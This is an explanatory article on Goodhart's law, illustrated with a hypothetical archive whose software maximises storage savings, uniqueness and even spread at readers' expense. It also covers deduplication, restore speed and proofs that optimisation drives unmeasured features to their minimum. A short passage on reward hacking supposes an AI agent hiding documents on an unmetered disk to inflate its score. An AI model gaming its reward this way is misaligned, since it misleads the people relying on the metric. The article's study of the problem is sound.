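# Goodhart's law in automated optimisation: when storage efficiency stands in for usability

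## What Goodhart's law says about goals and proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of something people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimise the measure. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made it in 1975 about monetary policy. Writers on education, public administration and machine learning have since adopted it, and it now covers any search for high scores, whether by a committee or a program. The problem is more serious with a program because it can try far more options than a committee can.

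### Goal, proxy and discrepancy

In a hypothetical document archive, a script reorganises the files to save as much storage as possible, because among archives that people keep in the ordinary way, the ones that waste little space have also been the ones where readers find, recognise and open the document they need.

That sentence holds nearly all the vocabulary. The *goal*, written G, is what the designer wants, here that readers find, recognise and open the right document. The *proxy* (or metric), written M, is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, and here it is the storage saved. The script is the *optimiser*, a word for any process that searches for options with a high proxy value, up to and including a trained AI system. The archives that people keep in the ordinary way are the *baseline*: the ordinary behaviour or set of options in which somebody saw the proxy track the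 goal, before any optimisation. The sentence leaves out only the *discrepancy*, written X, which is the difference between proxy and goal:

M = G + X

X is large for an archive that saves space through a trick that doesn't help readers, and small or negative for one that uses space on things readers find useful.

The equation holds for any proxy, excellent or useless, because X is just the difference between M and G when both are on the same scale. How well M works as a proxy depends on how X behaves. If X is small in the baseline, or varies independently of G, a high score is decent evidence of a good archive. But a search for high M gains as much from a unit of X as from a unit of G, and the score alone doesn't show which one increased.

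### From a footnote to a slogan

In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes where the idea came from. In the late 1960s Britain was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, which wanted ceilings on the growth of domestic credit. The Fund calculated these from a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The ceilings made sense only if that equation was reliable, so the Bank of England had Goodhart test it on British data. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported a quite stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure, £M3, which also counts interest-bearing deposits.

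The Bank concluded that if the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, then interest rates could control the money supply, and the government could drop the direct limits on bank lending that it had imposed more or less continuously since 1939. The government dropped them in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of its publication. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself, because it freed banks to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for M1 continued to work through the same period.

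Goodhart noticed that demand-for-money equations performed badly in most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and that almost everywhere the worst failure was in the equation for whichever kind of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He put this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the text as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." By 1997 Goodhart remembered it in a stronger form, without the words "tend to".

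This is thin evidence for a law, since it covers only a few countries over three turbulent years. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. If a central bank picks the indicator with the best past record, and all the records are noisy, that indicator will usually perform worse afterwards whether or not anyone uses it for control. This explanation fits Britain poorly, though, since the Bank preferred £M3 largely because it could trace movements in £M3 to the sources of credit behind them.

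The best-known wording came later, in Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, ties the remark to examination performance. Strathern's sentence is much easier to remember than Goodhart's version, but it leaves out two parts of it. Goodhart wrote about a regularity between quantities and about pressure, which comes in degrees. Read literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong, since plenty of targets remain fair measures as long as nobody pushes very hard to meet them.

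Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed within a few years of Goodhart's law, holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. It adds to Goodhart's law the point that the process itself, such as schooling or policing, suffers along with the indicator.

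In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, provides a mechanism for the pattern Goodhart had reported, and Goodhart himself points to it as the serious analytical side of his joke.

Campbell has a slightly better claim to priority than Goodhart because he was presenting his version in 1974, the year before the Australian conference. Manheim and Garrabrant grant that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) treats the two men as having noticed the problem independently, with Campbell first.

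### What collapses

Manheim and Garrabrant define the idea without reference to banking. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. If an old measure of usability no longer tracks usability because readers have switched from desks to phones, the law does not apply, since optimisation did not cause the collapse.

In their basic set-up, the person in charge, whom they call the regulator, wants a high G but knows too little to act on it, and so admits only those states of the system whose M reaches a chosen cut-off. This selection alone weakens the correlation between M and G. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation is then 0.71 across the whole baseline, but only 0.38 among the top tenth of states by M and 0.30 among the top hundredth. The admitted states are still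 better than average on the goal, but M is a much poorer guide to which of them is best.

The "collapse" can be quite mild, but it can also be severe. In the stage called over-optimisation, M may keep rising while G falls. The general statement of the law is not enough to predict which will happen in a given case, because that depends on how the optimiser gets its high scores.

### Selecting and intervening

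An optimiser can choose among options that already exist, or it can change one.

Storage savings can be increased by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing, for example, the archive with the largest savings from a hundred existing ones. The archives themselves don't change, so whatever relationship held between savings and usability across the hundred still holds, though the chosen archive is an unusual one. Intervention means using a script to merge, rename and delete things in a single archive until its savings rise. The script's edits are a new cause of savings that was absent when the baseline was observed, so the old relationship is no evidence of how those edits affect readers.

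Manheim and Garrabrant classify variants of the law partly by whether they involve selection or intervention. Selection can break a proxy in some ways, but intervention changes the system itself and so can introduce a further kind of error, which depends on what causes what. They also point out that this error requires no uncertainty or mistaken belief. The regulator may understand the relationship between proxy and goal correctly until the regulator's own action changes it. A useful check is to ask whether the same high score would have come with a high G if it had occurred without intervention. If it would have, and the score produced by intervention does not, the intervention is at fault.

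Automation somewhat blurs the line between selection and intervention. A script may draw up a hundred plans for reorganising an archive, compute the savings from each, and carry out the best. It selects among plans, but every plan is an intervention on the archive. Which description matters depends on where the evidence for the proxy came from. The script is selecting within its baseline if the designer saw savings correlate with usability among archives that similar scripts had already reorganised. If that evidence came only from archives that nobody had reorganised, the script is intervening, even if its code looks like a ranking.

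The British episode also looks like an intervention, and it didn't require anyone to game £M3. According to Goodhart, the authorities changed the rules under which banks competed, and this altered what £M3 measured.

With the distinction in hand, the four variants take a line each:

- **Regressional:** choosing a high proxy value also chooses a high error in the proxy.
- **Extremal:** the search reaches proxy values so far from the ordinary ones that the old relationship no longer holds there.
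- **Causal:** the regulator acts on the system to raise the metric, and the action breaks the link to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another party, with aims of its own, exploits the metric.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selecting on a proxy alone, while causal effects require an intervention. Adversarial effects require a second party, who may cause any of the other three. The variants often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant caution that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas originally discussed.

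### How hard the search pushes

*Optimisation pressure* means how strongly a search favours high proxy values. The clearest way to measure it is best-of-N selection, which draws N options at random from the baseline, scores each on the proxy M, and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when N = 1, and the pressure rises as N increases.

N measures the optimiser's effort, but comparing this optimiser with other kinds requires a measure of how far the results have moved from the baseline. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each option has a ratio between its probability under the optimiser and its probability in the baseline, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the options the optimiser actually returns. It is zero when the optimiser changes nothing.

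For best-of-N the answer comes out in a few lines. Give every option its rank u in the baseline, from 0 to 1, so that an option at u = 0.9 beats 90% of the others on the proxy. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lies below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. The corresponding density is N·u^(N−1), and since the density of a single draw is 1 everywhere, this is also the number of times likelier the option has become. Its logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log u. The average of log u for the best of N draws is −1/N. Substituting this gives

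KL = log N − (N−1)/N

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. The formula assumes independent draws and no ties; ties make the true distance smaller.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log N | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| (N−1)/N | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| KL divergence | 1.403 nats | 3.615 nats |
| Average rank of the winner | 91st percentile | 99th percentile |

Raising M from 10 to 100 therefore adds about 2.2 nats. If the proxy follows a normal curve, the winner's average score rises from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The gains shrink quickly as M grows, which is one reason people who want very high scores switch from sampling to editing.

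The same scale applies to a cut-off. Picking at random from the top tenth of the baseline gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.303 nats. This is stronger optimisation than best-of-10, because the best of ten draws misses the top tenth about 35% of the time.

The formula contains neither G nor X, so an excellent proxy and a worthless one both give 1.403 nats at N = 10. The divergence measures how far the search has moved from the baseline, but only the behaviour of X determines whether that move helped. Best-of-N can return only options that the baseline could have produced, a limit that other optimisers lack. A script that edits documents can produce archives that the baseline never would, and in that case the KL divergence is infinite.

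### Overfitting, misspecification and reward hacking

People often use Goodhart's law as a loose name for three other problems. All of them overlap with it.

Overfitting happens when a model learns the accidents of its training sample, so that it scores higher on that sample than on new data. If the archive's search function is tuned until it answers all 200 logged queries, but it does worse on next week's queries, the result is both overfitting and a Goodhart effect, with the training score as the proxy. Testing on fresh queries would expose the problem, and training on many more would reduce it. The script, however, measures storage savings exactly, over the whole archive, so if readers still cannot find anything, an unlucky sample is not the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant trace one common form of the law in machine learning to underfitting. Someone assumes a simple curve because the more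 complicated terms are small in the range they observed, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large.

A misspecified objective is wrong as written, before anybody optimises it. An objective for the archive that ignores file names is misspecified, and a Goodhart effect follows once a script starts replacing the names with short codes. But Goodhart's law can also apply without misspecification. Suppose the designer has readers rate how easily they find things, and the ratings are right on average but noisy. Ease of finding things is the correct quantity to measure, yet the best-rated of a hundred archives will still owe some of its lead to luck. An objective can also be misspecified without a Goodhart effect. If a sign error makes it reward slow retrieval, there was never a helpful relationship between the objective and usability for optimisation to destroy.

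Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward in a way that fails the reward's purpose. The term describes what an optimiser does, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens to the relationship between two quantities. An AI agent rewarded for freeing storage might move documents to a disk that the meter does not cover. This is reward hacking, and it is also a Goodhart effect, because the savings no longer track anything readers care about. With the noisy ratings, the Goodhart effect occurs without reward hacking. A script that picks the top-rated archive does what its designer hoped, but the rating still overstates how good that archive is.

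## Storage savings, uniqueness and even distribution as stand-ins for usability

The hypothetical archive holds a million documents averaging 2 MB each, or 2 TB in all, on 100 servers. (All figures about this archive are invented.) Software manages it, choosing each document's name, folder and number of copies. The software's score combines bytes saved, absence of duplicates, and how evenly the documents are spread across folders and servers. Computing all three takes minutes and requires no input from readers.

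Each of these is reasonable to measure. When an archive is full of redundant copies, readers have to guess which one is current. Two documents with the same name can overwrite each other, and a folder of 9,000 files is tedious to scroll through. So in the baseline, where people tidy an archive because they have to work in it, each part of the score plausibly rises with usability.

### What usability means

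The archive's goal G is an instance of usability. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, confirmed in 2023) formally defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context of use. Effectiveness concerns how accurate and complete the results are. Efficiency compares those results with the time, effort, money and materials that people use, and satisfaction covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses.

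A reader who opens the 2019 lease when she needs the 2021 one has an effectiveness problem. If she finds the right lease but it takes her twenty minutes, the problem is efficiency. If she then stops using the archive and asks a colleague to email her documents instead, the problem is satisfaction.

ISO explicitly treats usability as an outcome of using a product, not as an attribute of the product, although the product's attributes can contribute to it. The same archive may be usable for the clerk who filed the documents and unusable for an auditor who is new to it. Even a thorough inspection of the files therefore cannot determine G. Measuring it requires choosing the users, tasks and setting, and then observing those users at work.

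### Timing people as they look for files

In *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation*, Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues (2010) timed people as they navigated to their own files. They recruited 296 people, mostly students and employees at Sheffield University, partly by knocking on doors in halls of residence. They printed the list of recent documents from each participant's computer and filmed the screen while the participant navigated to every file on the list, starting from the desktop. To protect privacy, participants clicked on each file without opening it. The researchers collected 1,131 valid retrievals and timed the 5,035 steps in them frame by frame, counting each opened folder as a step.

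Participants found 94% of the files, in 14.76 seconds on average.

| Outcome | Share of retrievals | Average time | Average time per folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went straight to the file | 79% | 12.29 s | 2.72 s |
| Found it after a wrong turn | 15% | 27.82 s | 3.48 s |
| Did not find it | 6% | 45.05 s | 7.28 s |

The average time for failures excludes 24 of the 69, because in those cases the participant immediately admitted forgetting the location and did not try.

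The success rate is high partly because the test was easy. Participants looked for files they had recently opened on their own computers. Only 12% of retrievals ended in a default location such as My Documents, so the participants had made most of the folders themselves. Readers of an archive often want something old that somebody else filed. Bergman and colleagues did not test older files, but expect that people would do worse with them.

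The target files sat 2.86 folders deep on average, and the median folder along the way held 15 items. A linear regression on depth and folder size gave, in seconds,

retrieval time = 4.956 + 2.236 × depth + 0.106 × folder size

where folder size is the average number of files and subfolders in the folders on the path. Dividing 2.236 by 0.106 gives about 21, so going one level deeper costs as much time as scanning 21 more items. Bergman and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: once a folder would hold more than 21 items, add a level of subfolders.

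Software can compute depth and folder size for any layout, but this formula is a limited proxy for usability. It accounts for only 22% of the variation in retrieval times and ignores what file and folder names mean. The researchers write that meaning "undoubtedly affects navigation success and retrieval time", but they left it out because people organise their files so individually that its effects are hard to compare between people.

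A good search engine may not replace folders, at least for personal files, because people don't use search much to find them. Voit, Andrews and Slany cite an earlier survey by Bergman and others in which users estimated that they reached 56–68% of their files through folders and only 4–15% through search, often because they had forgotten where the file was. These estimates are old and rely on memory. Search surely matters more in a shared archive of a million documents, but it still needs words to match in the documents or their names.

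The Sheffield procedure took about ten minutes per person, or roughly 49 hours of participants' time in total, not counting the video analysis. A designer comparing two layouts would need about 720 retrievals on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 94% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. At Sheffield's rate of 3.8 retrievals per person, that means nearly 190 people for each layout. The true number is higher, because retrievals by the same person resemble one another. Testing a hundred candidate layouts this way would take more than 3,000 hours of readers' time, whereas a script can calculate the bytes saved by all hundred overnight.

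### How deduplication saves space

*Deduplication* means storing one copy of repeated data and replacing the other copies with references to it. Developers of AI systems do something related to their training data, but in storage the purpose is to buy fewer disks. Bletsch (2025), in *Storage Efficiency*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, breaks the procedure down roughly like this:

1. Cut the file into chunks.
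2. Compute a hash of each chunk, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. Identical chunks always have the same hash, and different chunks practically never do.
3. Look up the hash in a table of the chunks already in storage.
4. If the table contains it, record a reference to the stored chunk. Otherwise write the chunk to disk and add its hash to the table.

To open the file later, the system follows the references in order and joins the chunks together.

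How much duplication the system finds depends on where it cuts the file. If every chunk has the same length and someone adds a line at the top of a document, the text below shifts and every later chunk changes, so deduplication finds almost nothing in common between two nearly identical files. Systems usually solve this by basing the cuts on the content. The system slides a small window along the file, hashes the bytes inside it at every position, and ends a chunk wherever the hash equals a chosen value, such as zero. The cuts then move with the text, so only the chunks near the new line change. The length of the hash sets the average chunk size. A 13-bit hash equals zero on average once every 2^13 positions, which gives chunks of about 8 KB.

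The *data-reduction ratio* is the amount of data as users see it divided by the physical space it occupies. The fraction of space saved follows directly:

saving = 1 − 1/ratio

| Ratio | Saving | Space for the archive's 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 50% | 1,000 GB |
| 10:1 | 90% | 200 GB |
| 20:1 | 95% | 100 GB |
| 100:1 | 99% | 20 GB |

For 2,000 GB of data, going from a ratio of 1:1 to 2:1 frees 1,000 GB. Going from 20:1 to 100:1 frees only 80 GB, although the ratio rises fivefold. The ratio and the saving always rank two archives of the same data in the same order, so an optimiser can maximise either one on its own with the same result. The choice matters when the designer adds the number to other parts of a score. A score based on the ratio would continue to reward the software heavily for freeing the last 80 GB, even when doing so lowered the other parts of the score.

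High ratios mostly come from repetitive data. If thirty nightly backups of the archive each differ from the previous one by 1%, users see thirty full copies, but the disks hold only 1.29 copies (one plus 29 times 1%), for a ratio of about 23:1. The same software would achieve a far lower ratio on a collection of distinct documents with no backups. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which data people choose to count, so it is easy to inflate.

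Deduplication of this kind can serve users well. It works below the level of files, so every document keeps its name, folder and contents. The savings may allow more frequent backups, or ten more years of documents online. Bletsch notes that storage providers charge for the data their customers see and pay for the data they physically store, so better efficiency means more profit, "and the customer never has to know". That is reasonable as long as the customer's files open as quickly as before.

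### Scattered chunks and slow restores

Storage savings are often a poor stand-in for the usability of backups. People usually want to restore the most recent backup, but Lillibridge, Eshghi and Bhagwat (2013), in *Improving Restore Speed for Backup Systems that Use Inline Chunk-Based Deduplication*, report that doing so can become orders of magnitude slower over the lifetime of a deduplicating system.

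The cause is where the chunks are stored. *Reducing Fragmentation for In-line Deduplication Backup Storage via Exploiting Backup History*, by Fu, Feng and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which a backup system packs chunks of about 8 KB into *containers* of perhaps 4 MB and always reads a whole container at a time. This works well for the first backup, because chunks that belong together arrive together and land in the same container. A later backup consists mostly of references to chunks that earlier backups wrote, which are spread across many containers. To restore it, the system must read a container for every few chunks it needs and discard most of the contents.

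Fu and colleagues give a small example with two backups of 13 chunks each. Nine of the chunks in the second backup are already stored, so the system adds only four new ones. With memory for three containers, the system needs five container reads to restore the first backup and nine to restore the second. In their tests on Linux kernel versions, restore performance fell by a factor of 21.

The scattering also reduces the storage savings. If someone deletes the first backup in the example, four chunks become useless, but they sit in four different containers alongside chunks that the second backup still uses. The system can't reclaim that space until it has copied the useful chunks elsewhere, which is as slow as a restore.

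Lillibridge and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest, more memory for holding containers, made restores 5 to 16 times faster, with benefits continuing up to 8 GB per data stream. Another, the *forward assembly area*, uses the complete list of chunks that a restore will need. The system can look ahead in that list and put each chunk everywhere it belongs as soon as its container arrives. This made restores 2 to 4 times faster with the same amount of memory.

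The third remedy, *capping*, gives up some deduplication to make restores faster. The system divides the incoming backup into segments of, for example, 20 MB, and limits how many old containers each segment may refer to. If a segment exceeds the limit, the system keeps the references to the containers that supply the most chunks and writes new copies of the chunks from the others, even though those chunks are already on disk. Restores then need fewer containers. According to Lillibridge and colleagues, giving up as little as 8% of deduplication can make restores 2 to 6 times faster.

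If that 8% comes off the data-reduction ratio, an archive at 10:1 drops to 9.2:1. Its saving falls from 90% to 89.1%, and its 2 TB occupy 217 GB instead of 200 GB. Nearly any reader would accept using 17 GB more for restores that take a third of the time. The archive's software would reject the change because its score includes the extra 17 GB but not restore speed.

Methods developed since 2013 still store duplicate chunks to speed up restores, but they need fewer because they choose them better. Fu and colleagues observed that containers with few useful chunks for one backup usually have few for the next, so a system can record those containers after each backup and rewrite only their chunks the next time. They report restores 2.84 to 175.36 times faster after rewriting 0.5–2.03% of the data. That range of speedups is too wide to plan with, but even the smallest required little rewriting.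 Cao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Sliding Look-Back Window Assisted Data Chunk Rewriting for Improving Deduplication Restore Performance*, also improve on capping, especially where the system gives up little deduplication. StorageNewsletter, a trade publication, describes a scheme called InDe that restores data 1.3 to 2.4 times faster than capping and one other method.

Flash storage makes more difference than any of these to a reader who wants a single document. Suppose a hard disk takes 10 ms to reach a new position and then reads 200 MB a second, so that a 4 MB container takes 30 ms. A 2 MB document has about 250 chunks. If they are all in one container, the document arrives in 30 ms, but if each is in a different container, it takes 7.5 seconds. If a flash drive takes 0.1 ms to start and reads 2,000 MB a second, a container takes 2.1 ms and the worst case falls to about half a second.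 The scattered document is still 250 times slower than the compact one, because the system still reads 4 MB to obtain each 8 KB chunk. Few readers will mind waiting half a second, but even on flash the wasted reading matters a great deal to someone who has to restore all 2 TB after a failure.

### Names that never collide

An archive that merges the folders of forty departments will contain many documents with names like "Minutes" or "Budget final". The cleanest way to make names unique is to have computers generate them instead of letting people choose them. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024) sets out the internet standard for doing this. A UUID is a 128-bit number that any computer can generate without consulting a central register, at 10 million a second or more if necessary. The uses listed in the standard include file names.

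In the fully random version, 122 of the bits are random. If the archive names each of its million documents this way, the chance that any two names match is about 1 in 10^25, so the uniqueness part of the score is effectively perfect.

Software can also compute a name from the document's contents, with the same kind of hash that deduplication uses. Identical documents then get identical names, which makes duplicates easy to spot, and anyone can check that a file is undamaged by computing its hash again and comparing it with the name. But correcting a typo changes the name entirely, so a reader who wrote down the old name can't use it to find the corrected version.

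Here is the standard's own example of a UUID:

f81d4fae-7dec-11d0-a765-00a0c91e6bf6

The identifier uses an older, timestamp-based version of the format, and can be decoded with some arithmetic to a moment on 3 February 1997. No reader would guess that date by looking at it, let alone what kind of document it refers to.

There seems to be no good measure of how much such names hinder people, because Bergman and colleagues studied only folder structure. However, participants who never found the file spent 7.28 seconds on each folder, against 2.72 seconds for those who went straight to it. The researchers attribute this to people forgetting the location and scanning names for clues. If they are right, meaningful names matter most to people who don't already know where a document is, which includes nearly everyone using a shared archive.

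Unique identifiers work very well for programs. A link that uses one still works after somebody renames or moves the document, provided the identifier stays the same, and two offices can add documents at the same moment without overwriting each other's work. But random identifiers can slow a database. A database usually finds its records through a sorted index, and new random identifiers belong at random places in it, so the database has to update a different part of the index for each one. Davis and colleagues warn that the effect on performance "can be dramatic". They examined 16 schemes that developers had devised themselves to avoid this problem, and the standard now includes identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so that new ones go next to each other at the end of the index.

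Time-ordered identifiers are as unique as random ones for practical purposes, and they help readers slightly because sorting them by name also sorts them by age. They are still unreadable, and they reveal their creation time. A score based only on collisions is the same for both kinds.

The archive's uniqueness score also covers the documents themselves. Suppose the travel policy is in both the personnel folder and the finance folder because people look for it in both. With deduplication, the second entry takes up almost no space, so removing it barely increases the savings, but it does raise the uniqueness score. Readers who look for the policy in that folder will then no longer find it. People often use second routes to the same thing when they arrange their own files. In the Sheffield study, participants went through a desktop folder shortcut in 11% of retrievals. Many duplicates are clutter,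 though, and a reader who finds five slightly different copies of a contract would be glad to see four of them go. Counting copies doesn't distinguish useful duplicates from clutter.

### Spreading documents evenly

Spreading documents evenly over servers matters mainly for speed. Suppose the names of the archive's documents begin with a date, and each of the 100 servers stores a consecutive range of names. If the documents were created at a steady rate over the past ten years, every server holds about 10,000 of them, covering roughly five weeks. The documents are evenly spread, but if readers mostly want recent ones, as people do with their own files, one server handles most of the requests while the other 99 are nearly idle.

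Putting a few random characters in front of each name solves this by spreading each week's documents, and the requests for them, across all the servers. The servers no longer hold exactly equal numbers of documents, but the standard deviation is about 100, so nearly every server is within 3% of 10,000. Readers who follow a link to a particular document lose nothing and get it faster at busy times.

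Random prefixes make browsing harder. The system used to list the documents from the first week of October by reading one continuous stretch of names on one server. Now it must query all 100 servers and merge the results, unless it keeps a separate index by date. Anyone who looks at the names in alphabetical order sees a lease from 2017 next to last week's minutes. Whether random prefixes help therefore depends on how many readers arrive with an exact address and how many with only a rough idea of what they want, which the spread over servers doesn't measure.

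There is also a respectable argument for distributing documents evenly across folders. If folders hold n documents on average, with variance V, then a randomly chosen document is in a folder of n + V/n documents on average, because large folders contain more of the documents. Suppose an archive has 40,000 folders with an average of 25 documents and a standard deviation of 50. A randomly chosen document is then in a folder of 25 + 2,500/25 = 125 documents on average. Spreading the documents evenly reduces this to 25, so a reader who has reached the right folder has far less to scan.

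The easiest way to spread documents evenly is to give them random names and file them by those names. Each name is written in hexadecimal, which uses 16 digits. The first digit determines the top-level folder, the second digit the folder inside that, and so on for four levels. This produces 65,536 bottom-level folders of about 15 documents each, which matches the median folder size in the Sheffield study. Counting the root, the documents are five folders deep, and no folder has more than about 16 items on average. The study's regression predicts a retrieval time of 17.8 seconds for this layout, only about three seconds more than people took to find files in their own far smaller collections.

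A reader who knows a document's identifier may well manage that, but one who knows only that she needs the 2021 lease sees 16 folders named 0 to f and has no reason to choose one over another. On average she will have to open half of the 65,536 bottom folders. At 2.72 seconds each, the quickest pace in the Sheffield results, this takes about 25 hours, assuming she could recognise the lease by a random name. A searchable title would let her find it in seconds, but titles take up space and add nothing to the score.

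## Why optimisation removes what the metric leaves out

The hypothetical archive holds a million documents in 2 TB. Their titles, at 100 bytes each, take up 100 MB, or 1/20,000 of the total. Nobody tidying the archive by hand would delete every title to save so little, but a script designed only to raise the score will, because deleting them raises the score and incurs no penalty.

There is a general argument that optimisation tends to end this way:

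1. The proxy depends on only some of the features that matter to the goal.
2. Resources are limited, so features compete for them.
3. An optimiser that raises the proxy as far as possible therefore pushes every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible value.
4. That is bad.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the intuition in a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared such systems to the genie in the lamp and King Midas. There is a short proof that optimisation drives what the metric omits to its lowest values, but the claim that this is bad is much harder to defend, and it is false in some ordinary cases.

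### Why unmeasured features fall to their floor

The proof comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the designer cares about, and more of any feature is better. The goal G depends on all L features, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. Increasing any feature uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value.

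The optimiser starts from some initial state and moves by any route through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a human and a robot, but the robot could equally be a storage script.

The paper's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured feature is at its minimum there. If some unmeasured feature were even slightly above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it without changing the score, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. This would free resources for raising a measured feature. Resource use changes smoothly, so at least a tiny increase would fit within the resource limit, and any increase raises the score. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible score, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

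This proof doesn't depend on the size of the trade, so 100 MB of titles are no safer than 100 GB would be. But the optimiser only has a reason to reduce a feature if the feature takes up something it could use elsewhere, which the colour of the folder icons does not.

G doesn't appear in the proof either. Neth points out that the result therefore also covers proxies that people don't value and use only because they once correlated with something valuable. If readers cared about titles and didn't care about storage savings, the script would still delete the titles.

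Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimise revenue and engagement quality. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same with every other pair of features they tried as the proxy. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, optimisation ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1. Dividing the resources evenly would give a total of 20.

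### The archive on a budget

The archive can be reduced to two features. (All the numbers are invented.) Let m be storage savings and u be usability aids, such as titles, dates and second entries for documents that people look for in two places. Put both on a scale where m + u can be at most 10 and neither can fall below 0. Readers benefit from savings too, because savings pay for keeping more documents online, but each feature has diminishing returns:

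G = √m + √u

The script maximises m alone.

Suppose the archive starts at m = 3 and u = 3, or (3, 3). That uses 6 of the 10 units, so a script that wastes nothing can first take the 4 spare units. This moves the archive to (7, 3) and raises G from 3.46 to 4.38. Any further savings have to come out of usability aids. At (7, 3), another unit of savings is worth about 0.19 to readers, while a unit of aids is worth about 0.29, so G starts to fall and the script is over-optimising from this point on. It finishes at (10, 0) with G at 3.16, which is lower than where it started. The best archive would have been (5, 5), with G at 4.47.

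| Value of the archive | Start | G at the start | G when the budget runs out | G at (10, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √m + √u | (3, 3) | 3.46 | 4.38 | 3.16 |
| √m + √u | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| m + u | (3, 3) | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A neglected archive that starts at (1, 1) also ends at (10, 0), because savings are highest there regardless of the starting point. The script overshoots in this case too, and G falls from 4.00 at (9, 1) to 3.16, which is still well above its starting value of 2. If a unit of savings is always worth as much as a unit of aids, so that G = m + u, the script removes every aid and readers lose nothing.

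Even when the script starts from (3, 3), G stays above its starting value until the script has cut u to about 0.1, so the last 1% of the budget turns an improvement into a loss. The argument is about an optimiser that runs until it reaches the maximum, and many stop earlier.

The argument is also about features that the proxy omits completely. Suppose the script maximised 3√m + √u, which includes usability aids but gives savings three times their proper weight. It would stop at (9, 1), where G is 4.00, a decent result for a crude proxy. That result owes much to the curvature of the square roots, since a script that maximised 3m + u would go to (10, 0).

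### When this does harm

Whether (10, 0) is worse than the start depends on the shape of G, the budget and the starting point. The theorem about floors doesn't settle this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", so they look for a condition that guarantees harm.

The test they propose, which Neth calls *Compactness*, requires that for every level x, the set of states that are both affordable and worth at least x is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either unaffordable or worse than x. The test includes the budget but not the floors.

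In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if Compactness holds, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually push G below any given level, provided the floor of an unmeasured feature is low enough. If Compactness fails, this isn't guaranteed.

The proof starts with a level of value, say 2. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least 2 has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, lowering an unmeasured feature frees resources that can raise the score further. Every state with a higher score must be worth less than 2, so an optimiser that keeps improving its score must end up among those states.

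Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this wherever trades between features start out worthwhile and later stop being so. To capture this they define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value it adds per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the feature and C is the total cost. Sensitivity can fall as the feature grows because each extra unit adds less value, as with the archive's square roots, or because each extra unit adds more to C.

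In Neth's main example, a world contains x units of happiness and y units of beauty, neither below zero. Its value is x + y, and its resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, so each extra unit of happiness takes twice the resources of the one before. Maximising happiness alone ends near (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. Compactness holds whether the world started at (3, 3) or (2, 2), but the result is a serious loss from the first, which has a value of 6, and a slight gain from the second, which has a value of 4.

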